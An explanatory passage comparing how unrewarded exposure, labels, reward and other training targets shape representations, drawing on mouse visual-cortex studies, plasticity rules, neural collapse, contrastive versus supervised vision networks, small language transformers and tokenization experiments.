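Averages describe models best early in training. Adler and colleagues replaced each head's attention with its average in three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the replacement did not affect how well the models predicted text. It began to make predictions worse around the time the models learned to continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the same text, and the effect grew as training went on.

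## What unrewarded exposure does in animal brains

Animals offer the clearest test of what data does without a task, because their brains keep changing when the rewards stop. An experimenter can show the same pictures to two mice and give only one of them water for looking. If the same change appears in both mice, it did not require the reward. Data and task are harder to separate in a language model, because its text is both the data and the source of the training targets.

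Psychologists studied unrewarded exposure long before anyone could record from thousands of neurons. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran rats through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end every time, while others found none for the first six days and kept taking wrong turns. When food appeared on the seventh day, their errors dropped within a day or two to about the level of the rats that had always found food. Edward Tolman argued in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) that these rats had been learning the layout of the maze but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and AI systems often fail at it.

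The maze experiments measured only behaviour, so they could not show how the rats' brains had changed or whether food would have changed them differently. The rats given no food may also have had a small reward, since reaching the end got them out of the maze.

### Virtual corridors with and without water

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for such changes in the visual cortex of mice. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head held still while three screens showed it a virtual corridor four metres long. Photographs of natural textures covered the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. A sound played at a random point in every corridor. The task mice could get water after the sound in the leaf corridor but not in the circle corridor. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation only in the leaf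 corridor.

The unrewarded mice ran through the same corridors for a similar time and heard the same sounds, but never received water there. A control group ran through corridors with striped gratings on the walls, to show the effect of virtual reality without the textures. To keep the visual experience similar, the corridor moved at a constant speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough, and the analysis excluded periods when mice stood still, including when they stopped to drink. Only the task mice had restricted access to water, so the groups still differed in one way besides the reward.

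The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time with a microscope that detects fluorescence from active cells. For each neuron, they computed a selectivity index:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron with averages of 5 and 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in both corridors has a d′ of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues called a neuron selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. If a neuron's responses follow a bell curve and its d′ is 0.3, the corridor can be identified correctly from one reading only about 56% of the time, so reliable discrimination requires many neurons.

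The main comparison included 4 task mice, 9 unrewarded mice and 3 gratings mice. Many new selective neurons appeared in the medial visual areas, towards the midline of the brain, in the task mice and the unrewarded mice. The gratings mice showed no such change. The table gives the p-values for a change in the share of selective neurons. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. V1 is the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex.

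| Region | Task mice | Unrewarded mice | Gratings mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.940 | 0.212 | 0.146 |
| Medial | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.318 |
| Lateral | 0.034 | 0.245 | 0.063 |
| Anterior | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.655 |

These values do not quite match the paper's text, where Zhong and colleagues report no change in the lateral areas and a change in the anterior areas only with reward. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the lateral areas changed in the task mice, and the anterior areas changed in both the task and the unrewarded mice. Zhong and colleagues did not correct for testing several regions. A simple correction for four regions lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and only the medial changes in the task and unrewarded mice pass it.

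The medial result is therefore the most secure, and it shows that the change does not require reward. Reward might still add to the change. The reported tests compare each group with its own earlier state, and with only four task mice, they could easily miss a modest extra effect.

### Telling one leaf pattern from another

The new selectivity could have reflected places in the corridor rather than textures, so Zhong and colleagues introduced a second leaf corridor, made from different parts of the same photograph. Neurons that had learned a sequence of places would have fired in a similar order in both leaf corridors, but the two orders were uncorrelated in every region. The population's overall response to the new leaves was still closer to its response to the old leaves than to its response to the circles. This was also true in naive mice, which had never seen any of the corridors, so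 exposure did not create the distinction between leaves and circles. An untrained network can similarly separate some classes of input.

Exposure did change how the brain represented the two leaf patterns relative to each other. Zhong and colleagues' similarity index gives a new texture's position along a line through the space of neural activity, with the response to the original leaves at +1 and the response to the circles at −1. In naive mice, the second leaf pattern lay towards the leaf end. After further exposure it moved towards 0, so its difference from the midpoint was mostly at right angles to the line. This change, called orthogonalisation, makes two similar stimuli easier to tell apart without making the response to the new leaves resemble the response to circles.

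For the task mice, only the original leaves led to water, and they eventually stopped licking at the second pattern. The unrewarded mice's responses to the two patterns also became more orthogonal in all four regions, most strongly in the medial areas, although these mice had no reward to gain from telling the patterns apart. Both groups had more medial neurons that distinguished the two leaf patterns than naive mice did, but the gratings mice showed no such increase. When a third leaf pattern appeared, the task mice did not lick at it. In both groups, the neural responses to it were closer to those for the second pattern than to those for the original, which the mice had by then been seeing for about four weeks.

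### What reward added

Zhong and colleagues also looked for signals that only the task mice had. They found neurons in the anterior visual areas that became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water arrived. To count these neurons, they compared trials with a late sound to trials with an early one, because a signal of expected water should last longer when the water comes late. The share of these neurons rose with training in the task mice (p = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded mice (p = 0.71).

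Licking alone does not explain this signal, which began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, when licking increased sharply. At first the signal also appeared in the second leaf corridor, more strongly on trials when the mouse licked there, but it faded once the mice had learned that this corridor had no water. The activity of the medial neurons did not vary with the mouse's choice in this way. In these mice, exposure was enough to change how the cortex represented the textures, and reward added a prediction of what the textures would lead to.

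### Does exposure speed up later learning?

If exposure builds a useful representation, it should make a later task easier, as in Blodgett's maze. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 23 new mice. For ten days, without reward, eleven mice ran through virtual corridors with natural textures and seven ran through corridors with gratings. The other five had no virtual reality beforehand. All the mice then trained for five days to find water in one of two corridors with natural textures. The first group trained on the same pair of textures they had already seen.

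These eleven mice learned faster than the mice with no exposure (p ≈ 0.005 on each of the first two days). By the fifth day, all three groups discriminated well and did not differ measurably. The comparison with the gratings mice matters more, because it separates knowledge of the textures from familiarity with the apparatus. Those two groups differed significantly only on the second day (p = 0.035), and the difference would not remain significant after correcting for tests on five days. The gratings mice did better than the mice without exposure on the first day (p = 0.008), so getting used to virtual reality probably accounts for part of the benefit. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence than the behavioural test for learning specific to the textures.

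Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2024), in *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, found a similar benefit with sounds. Their mice heard a short sweep in pitch and had to go left for a rising sweep and right for a falling one. Some mice only trained on this task. Others also heard about 3,600 sweeps a day in their home cages, either before the main training or between training sessions. The passively exposed mice reached 70% correct sooner, and the timing of the exposure made no measurable difference. The exposed mice were also better at sweeps of intermediate steepness, which they had heard in their cages but never practised in the task.

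Exposure did not raise the level the mice finally reached, since those without it caught up after three more weeks. The main comparison covers only some of the 27 mice, because Schmid and colleagues divided each group into fast and slow learners and concentrated on the fast ones. For the mice without exposure, treating them as a single population fitted the data better than splitting them. The nine slow learners showed the same trend, but it was not significant.

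### Which networks learn like the mice

Schmid and colleagues did not record neurons, so they used small artificial networks to explore what exposure might have changed. The networks received noisy inputs that stood for the sweeps, with labels during training but not during passive exposure. In the simplest network, a single output neuron learned from the labels by gradient descent and from all inputs by Oja's rule. Exposure before training did not help this network on average. The two kinds of sweep differed along the direction of greatest variance, so Oja's rule found that direction, but without labels it could not determine which end meant "left". Half of the networks therefore started training with the right answer and half with its exact opposite.

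Adding a layer helped only when the early layer learned without labels and the output layer learned from them. Exposure then sped up later training, as it had in the mice, because the early layer had already made the sweeps easier to separate and the output layer only had to learn which category went with which side. When the two layers' ways of learning were swapped, exposure before training left the internal representation unchanged and gave no benefit.

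This advantage depends on which feature the task requires. In the colour and shape example, Oja's rule kept only colour, so exposure would help a viewer who later has to sort by colour but harm one who has to sort by shape. Similarly, in Schmid and colleagues' network, exposure made learning worse when the sweeps differed along the direction with the second-largest variance. An unsupervised rule that preserved several directions removed this problem, but exposure between training sessions then helped less than exposure before training, unlike in the mice.

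Only one network reproduced all the main results, and its early layer learned both with and without labels. In this network, the weight changes from exposure and from training pointed in more similar directions when the two alternated, which may explain why the timing of exposure made so little difference in the mice. The evidence for this combination is limited because Schmid and colleagues changed the input statistics along with the learning rule and chose each network's settings separately. The simpler point, that exposure has to change an early layer if it is to help before any training, does not depend on these details.

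### Why primary visual cortex can give a different answer

An earlier experiment, reported in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (Henschke, Dylda and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict the idea that exposure is enough. The researchers showed mice one striped grating for 15 minutes a day over five days. Before and after, they measured how neurons in an upper layer of V1 responded to gratings of four orientations. Seven groups of nine mice differed in whether they received water, whether their running controlled the movement of the stripes, and whether they saw the grating between the two measurements.

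The share of neurons selective for the repeated grating rose only in the groups that received water. Water at random points in the virtual corridor was enough, so the mice did not have to learn a task. Without water, the share did not change when the grating covered the corridor walls, and it fell when the grating moved at a fixed speed on a single screen. On the test days only, the mice also saw a grating at right angles to the repeated one. Responses to this second grating did not change significantly in any of the four groups of the first comparison, so the effects were specific to the repeated stimulus.

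Neither study found an overall increase in selective neurons in V1 without reward. The large increase that Zhong and colleagues found was in the medial areas, which Henschke and colleagues did not record. The studies do conflict on V1 in rewarded mice, where Henschke and colleagues found an increase and Zhong and colleagues did not.

The studies measured different things, which may explain part of this conflict. Zhong and colleagues counted neurons that distinguished two textures, both of which the mice had seen many times. If responses to both textures grew by the same amount, d′ might not change. Henschke and colleagues compared a repeated grating with orientations that the mice had hardly seen, so a stronger response to the repeated grating would show up directly. The corridor experiment also included mice exposed to gratings, but it tested whether this exposure changed their responses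 to natural textures, not to the gratings themselves, so it does not settle the matter.

The amount of exposure also differed. Five 15-minute sessions total 75 minutes, compared with about two weeks in the corridors. Henschke and colleagues cite earlier work in which V1 responses did shift towards a grating that mice viewed without reward for an hour a day while running. Running itself may promote such changes. In Henschke and colleagues' own experiment, the rewarded mice ran 80% of the time and the unrewarded mice 34%. Within each group, mice that ran more did not show larger changes, which is evidence against running as the main cause, but Henschke and colleagues allow that it might matter above some threshold. Zhong and colleagues' unrewarded mice had to run to move through the corridor.

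Predictability could explain why the response sometimes fell. It fell only when the stripes moved at a constant speed unrelated to the mouse's movement, and Henschke and colleagues suggest that the brain responds less to stimuli that prove irrelevant. Recording V1 and the medial areas in the same mice, with the same amount of running and exposure to both gratings and natural textures, would help decide between these explanations.

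Vision researchers also dispute whether people learn a background feature only when it coincides with something rewarding. In *Perceptual learning of task-irrelevant features depends on the sensory context*, Bruns and Watanabe (2019) asked 28 adults to pick out digits from a stream of letters while barely coherent dots drifted in the background. One direction of motion always accompanied the digits, and other directions accompanied only the letters. Recognising a digit is thought to trigger an internal reward, so if learning required reward, people should have improved only on the direction paired with digits. But they improved on that direction only when the other directions were within 10 degrees of it. When the others were 60 degrees away, people improved on those instead. This counts against a strict reward requirement, but the evidence is weak, because the improvements appeared at only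 one of two difficulty levels and the interaction that tests this difference just missed significance (p = 0.051).

### A local rule that favours what stays the same

Exposure effects without reward require some rule by which synapses can change. Oja's rule alone is a poor candidate, since it can discard the feature that matters. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, proposed a rule that also uses the order in which stimuli arrive. For a neuron whose output z is a weighted sum of its inputs x, the change in a weight is

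Δw = η x [ −Δz + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄) ]

where Δz is the change in the neuron's output since the previous moment, z̄ is its average output, σ² is the variance of its output and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The term −Δz works against any change in the output, so the neuron comes to respond alike to things that follow each other closely. On its own, it would silence the neuron, since an output of zero never changes. The other term is Hebbian. It pushes the output away from its average, and it pushes harder when the output has varied little.

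Suppose the four coloured shapes appear as a film. Between frames, the colour switches at random, while the shape has only a one in twenty chance of changing. The average squared change from frame to frame is then 18 for colour and 0.2 for shape. Dividing by their variances of 9 and 1 gives 2 for colour and 0.2 for shape. Oja's rule still selects colour, because it does not depend on the order of the frames. Halvagal and Zenke's rule selects shape, because shape changes less relative to its variance. Shuffling the frames would remove this advantage without changing how often each picture appears.

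Halvagal and Zenke applied the rule separately in each layer of a deep network and added a term to keep neurons from all learning the same thing. They trained the network on pairs of altered versions of the same photograph instead of film. A linear probe identified the objects in new photographs with 63.2% accuracy, compared with 31.6% from the raw pixels. Without the predictive term, accuracy fell to 27.0%, even though the effective dimension of the representation rose from about 15 to about 50. The Hebbian term therefore spread the representation over more directions, but not the ones that distinguished objects.

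In Halvagal and Zenke's network, the same rule reproduced an exposure effect that Nuo Li and James DiCarlo had found in monkeys. Li and DiCarlo showed monkeys an object off to one side and swapped it for a different one while the monkey moved its eyes towards it. Neurons that had responded more to one of the two objects gradually lost that preference at the position where the swaps happened, but kept it elsewhere. This fits the idea that the visual system treats whatever appears in quick succession as the same object.

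Mice that ran through Zhong and colleagues' corridors without stopping saw the same texture for nearly seven seconds at a time, so a rule of this kind should favour neurons that distinguish textures. Halvagal and Zenke did not simulate that experiment, but their rule makes a more direct prediction about single neurons. When an input fires just before a neuron does, their connection should strengthen if the neuron has been quiet for a long time, as in classic experiments, but weaken if the neuron's activity has recently varied a great deal.

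### Compressing natural images layer by layer

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested what a network can learn when every layer learns from variance alone. Efficient coding is the idea that neurons carry as much information as possible about natural inputs within their biological limits. Each layer of their 11-layer network first applies fixed filters that detect edges and coarse patterns. It then finds the principal components of the filters' output and passes on only those with the most variance. The network uses no labels, and no layer receives an error signal from a later one.

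After training on only 10,000 photographs, the last layer responded to objects, textures and shapes. To check whether these features made sense to people, Passi and colleagues showed volunteers photographs that strongly activated one unit and asked which of two other sets they resembled. The volunteers chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for a network trained with labels on a million images. When only the last layer learned, they were right 60% of the time, so the result depended on compressing the images at every stage. Even after learning from 1,000 images, the network also predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs better than its untrained version did.

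Labels were still necessary for good classification. The fixed filters also gave the network a head start, because it did not have to learn to detect edges. But the small number of images suggests that a brain could adapt this way quickly. Passi and colleagues predict that when people see unfamiliar kinds of images, with no task or feedback, their visual system will shift towards the features that vary most, perhaps within minutes to hours.

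This prediction differs from that of Halvagal and Zenke's rule when the most variable feature is also the least stable. After watching the film of coloured shapes without a task, viewers should become better at distinguishing similar colours if variance drives the change, and similar shapes if stability over time does.

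## What labels, feedback and other targets do to representations

In Zhong and colleagues' corridor experiments, mice that never received a reward developed many of the same changes in their visual cortex as mice that did. A task can still strengthen some features and weaken others. Artificial networks are better for studying such effects, because an experimenter can give copies of a network the same starting weights and the same kind of pictures and change only the labels.

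### Training on colour, shape or texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on drawings of simple objects. Each drawing had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, combined independently. They used two standard image-network designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained each network to name only one of the three features. They then fitted linear probes for all three features to the trained networks and to untrained copies.

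Probes could already decode much of this information from the untrained networks. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, the last layer that scans the picture with small filters, identified colour without error. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was hardest. Hermann and Lampinen also used pictures of large letters built from small copies of a different letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified the large letter and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

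After training, probes for the target feature were more accurate than on the untrained network, unless they had already been perfect. Probes for the non-target features were less accurate than before but still above chance. This drop fits neither side of a disagreement among researchers about whether networks discard irrelevant information or simply ignore it. Discarding colour, for example, would have reduced the probe to chance, and ignoring it would have left the probe as accurate as on the untrained network.

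Having few hidden units may explain part of the loss. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's last two hidden layers to 29 units for these drawings and tested no other widths. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with strings of letters, networks with fewer hidden units retained less irrelevant information. But non-target features also became harder to decode in ResNet-50, whose hidden layers Hermann and Lampinen had not narrowed.

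Later studies found a similar pattern in other networks. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024), a vision network had to report the direction of a target among distracting objects. Information about irrelevant features rose and then fell from the early layers to the late ones, but never disappeared. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) used networks that had to remember objects over several steps. Both relevant and irrelevant features were decodable when an object appeared, but the networks encoded the relevant ones more robustly.

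### Why the label alone does not decide which features survive

In real photographs, several features often predict the same label. Hermann and Lampinen imitated this by matching two features perfectly, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. A network could use either feature or both to predict the label, but it always represented one much more clearly than the other. It represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, which is also the order of decodability in untrained networks. The less clearly represented feature sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

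In another experiment, networks preferred an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time to a difficult one that matched it 90% of the time. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits carried the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can detect, and the other 16 carried the difficult one, which takes more than one layer to detect. Probes could read the easy feature even when it was unrelated to the label, but they could reliably read the difficult one only when the network was using it. Whether a network represents a feature that isn't a target therefore depends partly on how hard the feature is to extract.

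Easy features also dominate comparisons between networks. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard feature, its representation was very similar, as measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), to that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Two networks trained to report different features of drawings were less similar to each other than to an untrained network. This may be because each objective moves the representation away from its starting point in a different direction.

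### A weakened feature can be hidden or gone

A feature that disappears from a network's output may remain in its hidden layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this in small networks trained to compress 16 input features into 4 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A second phase then suppressed one feature in the output. The study scored how well the output distinguished inputs with that feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the hidden layer frozen, the average score across 30 networks fell from 0.795 to 0.540. Putting back the old output weights and bias (a constant added to the output) necessarily restored the original score exactly, because the hidden representation had not changed.

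When the hidden layer could also change, the score fell to 0.546, almost the same as with the layer frozen. But restoring the bias now gave 0.519, whereas it had raised the score to 0.658 with the frozen layer. Two networks can therefore score about equally low on a feature but differ in how easily that feature can be recovered.

Some information becomes easier to read from a network during training even though the loss doesn't reward it. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) chose random directions in a layer before training and kept them fixed. They then measured how well activity along each direction predicted the size of the finished network's error on each input. In a network that estimates the angles of surfaces in photographs, the average share of the variation in error that one direction could predict rose from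 2.8% to 6.4%. The share also rose in a network that filled in missing parts of pictures, but it stayed near its initial level in a network that classified pictures.

In the first two tasks, the best output is an average of the plausible answers, so the loss does not require the network to represent its uncertainty, and any information about difficulty is a side effect. The effect was small, though. When Chandrasekhar and Melnyk removed the directions that the output layer uses, their linear measure no longer rose for surface angles, although a non-linear measure still did.

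Irrelevant data can also change what single units respond to without changing the representation's geometry. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), a network reproduced a position on a ring while other inputs carried random noise. After the network had solved the task, further training kept changing which positions each hidden unit responded to, and stronger noise sped up this change. The similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable, so RSA would have shown almost no change.

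### Neural collapse

Late in training, classification labels have a further effect called neural collapse. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, its loss can keep falling, because the loss also depends on the network's confidence. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho observed in 2020 that during this stage the representations of each class in the last hidden layer gather at their average, and the class averages lie equally far apart. According to *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) and *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), the output weights for each class come to point in the direction of its average, and the network chooses the class whose average is nearest.

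With three classes, the class averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from the centre, is −1/(C − 1). The representation then spreads equally over C − 1 directions, so a layer of 500 units trained on ten classes would have an effective dimension of 9.

A simplified argument shows why labels favour gathering each class at one point and spacing the classes equally. Suppose the output weights are fixed and each example's representation can move freely. The usual classification loss is convex in the representation, so the loss at the average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses. Moving the representations of all cat pictures to their average therefore cannot increase the loss, and if training also penalises long vectors, the move reduces that penalty.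 When all classes are equally common, the loss gives no advantage to placing one pair of classes closer together than another. *Heads collapse, features stay* describes this arrangement as provably optimal for standard supervised objectives. In a real network, representations cannot move freely because the same weights process every picture.

Complete collapse would remove every non-target feature from the last hidden layer. If all training pictures of cats produced the same point in that layer, no probe could distinguish the black cats from the white ones. Hermann and Lampinen could still decode non-target features with probes, so their networks had not completely collapsed on the pictures they tested.

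Later work suggests that complete collapse is an extreme case. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the original results differed greatly between datasets. The ratio of variance within classes to variance between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. On ImageNet, then, the examples of a class still varied more than the class averages did. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that variation within classes did not approach zero in a ResNet-50 on two sets of photographs or in BERT on two sets of texts, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

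Neural collapse can affect representations before it is complete. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly observed its geometric patterns earlier in training, across different architectures and tasks. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that later work also found a weaker form in intermediate layers. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) treats collapse and the fall in training loss as separate processes that need not converge together, so the loss is a poor guide to how far collapse has gone. Training on labels moves a representation towards equally spaced classes, and how far it moves depends on the data, the architecture and the length of training.

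### Vision networks trained with and without labels

If labels have their strongest effect near the output, a network trained without them should look most different there. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, tested this with SimCLR, a contrastive method. SimCLR makes two randomly altered versions of every photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network has to give the two versions similar outputs while keeping them apart from all the others. For one version, the loss is

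loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to its partner, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the similarities s to every other picture in the group, including the partner. Suppose τ is 0.5, the similarity to the partner is 0.9 and the similarities to two other pictures are 0.1 and 0. The fraction is then 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22 + 1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Raising the similarity to the partner or lowering the others reduces it.

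Grigg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on small photographs of ten kinds of objects, some with SimCLR and some with labels, and compared their representations using CKA. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so one can compare either the running totals or the separate additions. The two kinds of network built up similar running totals in their early and middle layers, but the additions were similar only in the first few layers.

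In the last few layers, the running totals quickly diverged too. Those of the supervised networks moved sharply towards the arrangement of the ten classes, while those of the SimCLR networks became insensitive to cropping and the other alterations. Linear probes for the class still became more accurate with depth in both. Learning to ignore the alterations also brought pictures of the same class closer together, but learning the classes did not make the supervised networks insensitive to the alterations.

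Besides using different objectives, Grigg and colleagues trained SimCLR for 1,300 passes through the data with strong alterations, and the supervised networks for 300 passes with weaker ones. *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks* (Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi, 2025) removed one of these differences by applying the same alterations in supervised training. Its SimCLR network grouped object categories in ways that resembled human judgements of meaning, which supports the idea that class structure can form without labels.

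Networks whose last layers differ can still behave alike. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) compared 8 contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones. A contrastive and a supervised network made errors on the same pictures about as consistently as two networks of the same kind. However, the contrastive networks needed a classifier trained with labels to name objects, and adding it may have made the two groups' errors more similar.

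### Prediction and feedback in a small artificial language

A text model can also learn the same material with or without feedback. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Brocanto2, an invented language for describing moves in a board game. It has nouns for the game pieces, verbs for the moves, and rules for word order and gender. Its vocabulary is so small that the researchers could write out all 1,092 possible items.

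The researchers trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with two hidden layers each. The prediction model learned to predict the next token in grammatical sentences. The feedback model learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using a label for each sentence. A third model combined both objectives. The prediction model produced a new grammatical sentence in 91% of its attempts, and the feedback model judged grammar with 100% accuracy. The combined model scored 96% on producing sentences and 97% on judging them.

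Another model learned the same judgements from reward. It tried an answer, received a reward that depended on whether the answer was correct, and became more likely to repeat answers that earned more. Because there were only two possible answers, learning that one was wrong revealed the right one. Reward therefore carried the same information as a label in this case, but the training method used it differently.

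Yang and colleagues compared the models by RSA. They also trained ten copies each of the prediction, feedback and reward models from different starting weights, which shows how similar two models are when only chance separates them:

| Models compared | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Two prediction models | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Two feedback models | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Two reward models | 0.733 | 0.695 |
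| Combined and feedback | 0.357 | 0.543 |
| Combined and prediction | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Prediction and feedback | 0.081 | 0.076 |

The similarity between the prediction and feedback models is close to zero, while copies with the same objective closely resemble each other, so different starting weights cannot explain the gap. These models already differed in the first hidden layer, unlike Grigg and colleagues' vision networks, but they have only two hidden layers and therefore no middle layers that might have been similar. As with networks A and B, a low RSA score could also mean that the two models represent the same features with different emphasis.

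Yang and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the objective, because the inputs and the supervision also differed. The prediction model never saw an ungrammatical sentence, while half of the feedback model's sentences were ungrammatical. The combined model partly controls for this, since it trained on the same mixture of sentences as the feedback model. Adding prediction to the objective lowered the similarity to 0.357 and 0.543, well below the similarity of about 0.77 between two feedback models. This suggests that the objective contributes a good deal by itself, although they report no repeated runs of the combined model.

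They also compared the models with brain activity in 102 adults, scanned on the first of seven days of training. During the scan, the adults heard phrases in the language, judged whether each was grammatical and saw whether they had been right. This is the feedback model's task, but the prediction model accounted for the largest share of the variation in brain activity that only one model could explain. It matched brain activity significantly better than the other models in 8 of 12 brain networks. A version trained on twice as many grammatical items gave the same result, so the size of its training set was not the reason. The reward model's representations did not match brain activity significantly, even though it judged grammar with about 96% accuracy.

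The feedback model's match is harder to interpret. Its copies had similar internal representations, but the maps of where they matched the brain barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.11 to 0.13, compared with about 0.86 for the prediction model. Yet brain activity related to the feedback model was more useful for predicting who would learn well. Models fitted to each person's early answers predicted scores on new sentences on the seventh day with a correlation of 0.27. Adding brain activity related to the feedback model raised this to 0.43, while adding activity related to the prediction model did not significantly improve it. The difference between the two kinds of brain activity was only just significant (p = 0.047). Unlike the models, people had also learned other languages before, so a resemblance to the prediction model does not show that they learned Brocanto2 by prediction.

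### When the size of a token sets the target

The target's effect is easier to isolate in arithmetic, because one can change the target without changing the question, the answer or the input. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some language models write 578 as a single token, while others write it as 5, 7 and 8. A model must complete one output token each time it runs, so the size of the output tokens determines how much of the answer it has to compute at once. Tokenization therefore affects the target too, although it is usually treated as a choice about the input.

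The researchers varied the two sides independently. They calculated the loss only on the answer and wrote numbers backwards, with the units first, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. As in addition on paper, this order lets the model work out each digit without knowing the later ones. They then fitted linear probes for each digit of the answer at the equals sign, before the model had written any of it.

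| Question written as | Answer written as | Correct answers | Answer digits that probes could read in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

How the question was written made little difference to which digits the probes could read. When the answer was written as separate digits, the model represented the first one it had to write, the units digit, and probes for the other two stayed near chance. When the answer was a single token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The first and third rows of the table have identical inputs and correct answers, so the form of the target must account for the difference.

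Baeumel and colleagues then wrote the numbers in the normal order. In 347 + 256 = 603, the first digit is 6 only because the units carry 1 to the tens and the tens carry 1 to the hundreds. The loss at the equals sign still covers only the first digit, but predicting that digit correctly requires information about the later ones. In the model that used single digits for both input and output, probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29, where chance is 0.10. In the model that took whole numbers as input and produced single digits, it rose from 0.12 to 0.69, and accuracy for the third digit rose from 0.18 to 0.56. Training can therefore lead a model to represent a feature that isn't part of the target, when computing the target depends on that feature.

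These results come from small models on one task. A failed probe does not prove that a digit is absent, though Baeumel and colleagues found the same pattern with non-linear probes. Commercial language models use the same set of tokens for input and output, so no one can separate the effects of input tokens from those of output tokens after training. Two such models that split numbers into tokens differently also had different training targets, even if they learned from the same text.

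### How label-free training tells a network what to ignore

SimCLR needs no labels, but someone has to choose how to alter the photographs. In Kataoka and colleagues' version, a crop may keep as little as 8% of the picture, half of the pictures are mirrored, and a fifth lose their colour. Each alteration pushes the network to ignore what it changes, because the loss falls when the network represents two versions of the same picture alike. If the coloured shapes were randomly recoloured, shape would be the only feature that the two versions shared, so the network would learn to keep shape without shape labels.

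Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that choosing which changes to an image a network should ignore is a form of human supervision. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a network that ignores mirroring loses nothing useful for naming animals. But mirroring a road sign can reverse its meaning, and a network trained to ignore that difference would learn to discard information that a driver needs. Whoever decides to use mirroring therefore has to know something about the task that the representation will later serve.

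It is hard to attribute a difference between two networks to the absence of labels when their training images were also altered in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues found that SimCLR networks coped better than most others with certain kinds of image noise and relied somewhat less on texture. They left open whether the contrastive objective or the choice of alterations was responsible. Earlier work they cite found that alterations affect a network's preference for shape over texture more than its architecture or training objective does.

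People also influence training through the photographs they select. In the top image search results Lao shows for tigers, the animals are mostly in the middle of the frame and in standard poses. In the results for cups, the handles often point right. Photographers and dataset builders tend to put one object in the centre, and contrastive training depends on this. Two crops from a portrait of a tiger probably both show the tiger, but two from a street scene may show a bus and a tree, and the loss would still push the network to represent them alike.

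As evidence, Lao plots the performance of DINO against the amount of unlabelled training data. DINO is a family of vision models that learn to give matching outputs for different crops of a picture. The measure is how well a linear classifier on the finished representation recognises objects in ImageNet. Performance improves with more data as long as the pictures centre on objects, but it drops when the added pictures are more general.

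The chart does not show why the models rank as they do. It refers to two papers about different generations of DINO, so the training method may have changed along with the pictures. ImageNet also consists mostly of photographs with one main object, which favours models trained on similar photographs. A test on street scenes might rank the models differently. A stronger experiment would keep the method and the number of pictures fixed, vary only how many centre on an object, and test the resulting models on both kinds of picture.

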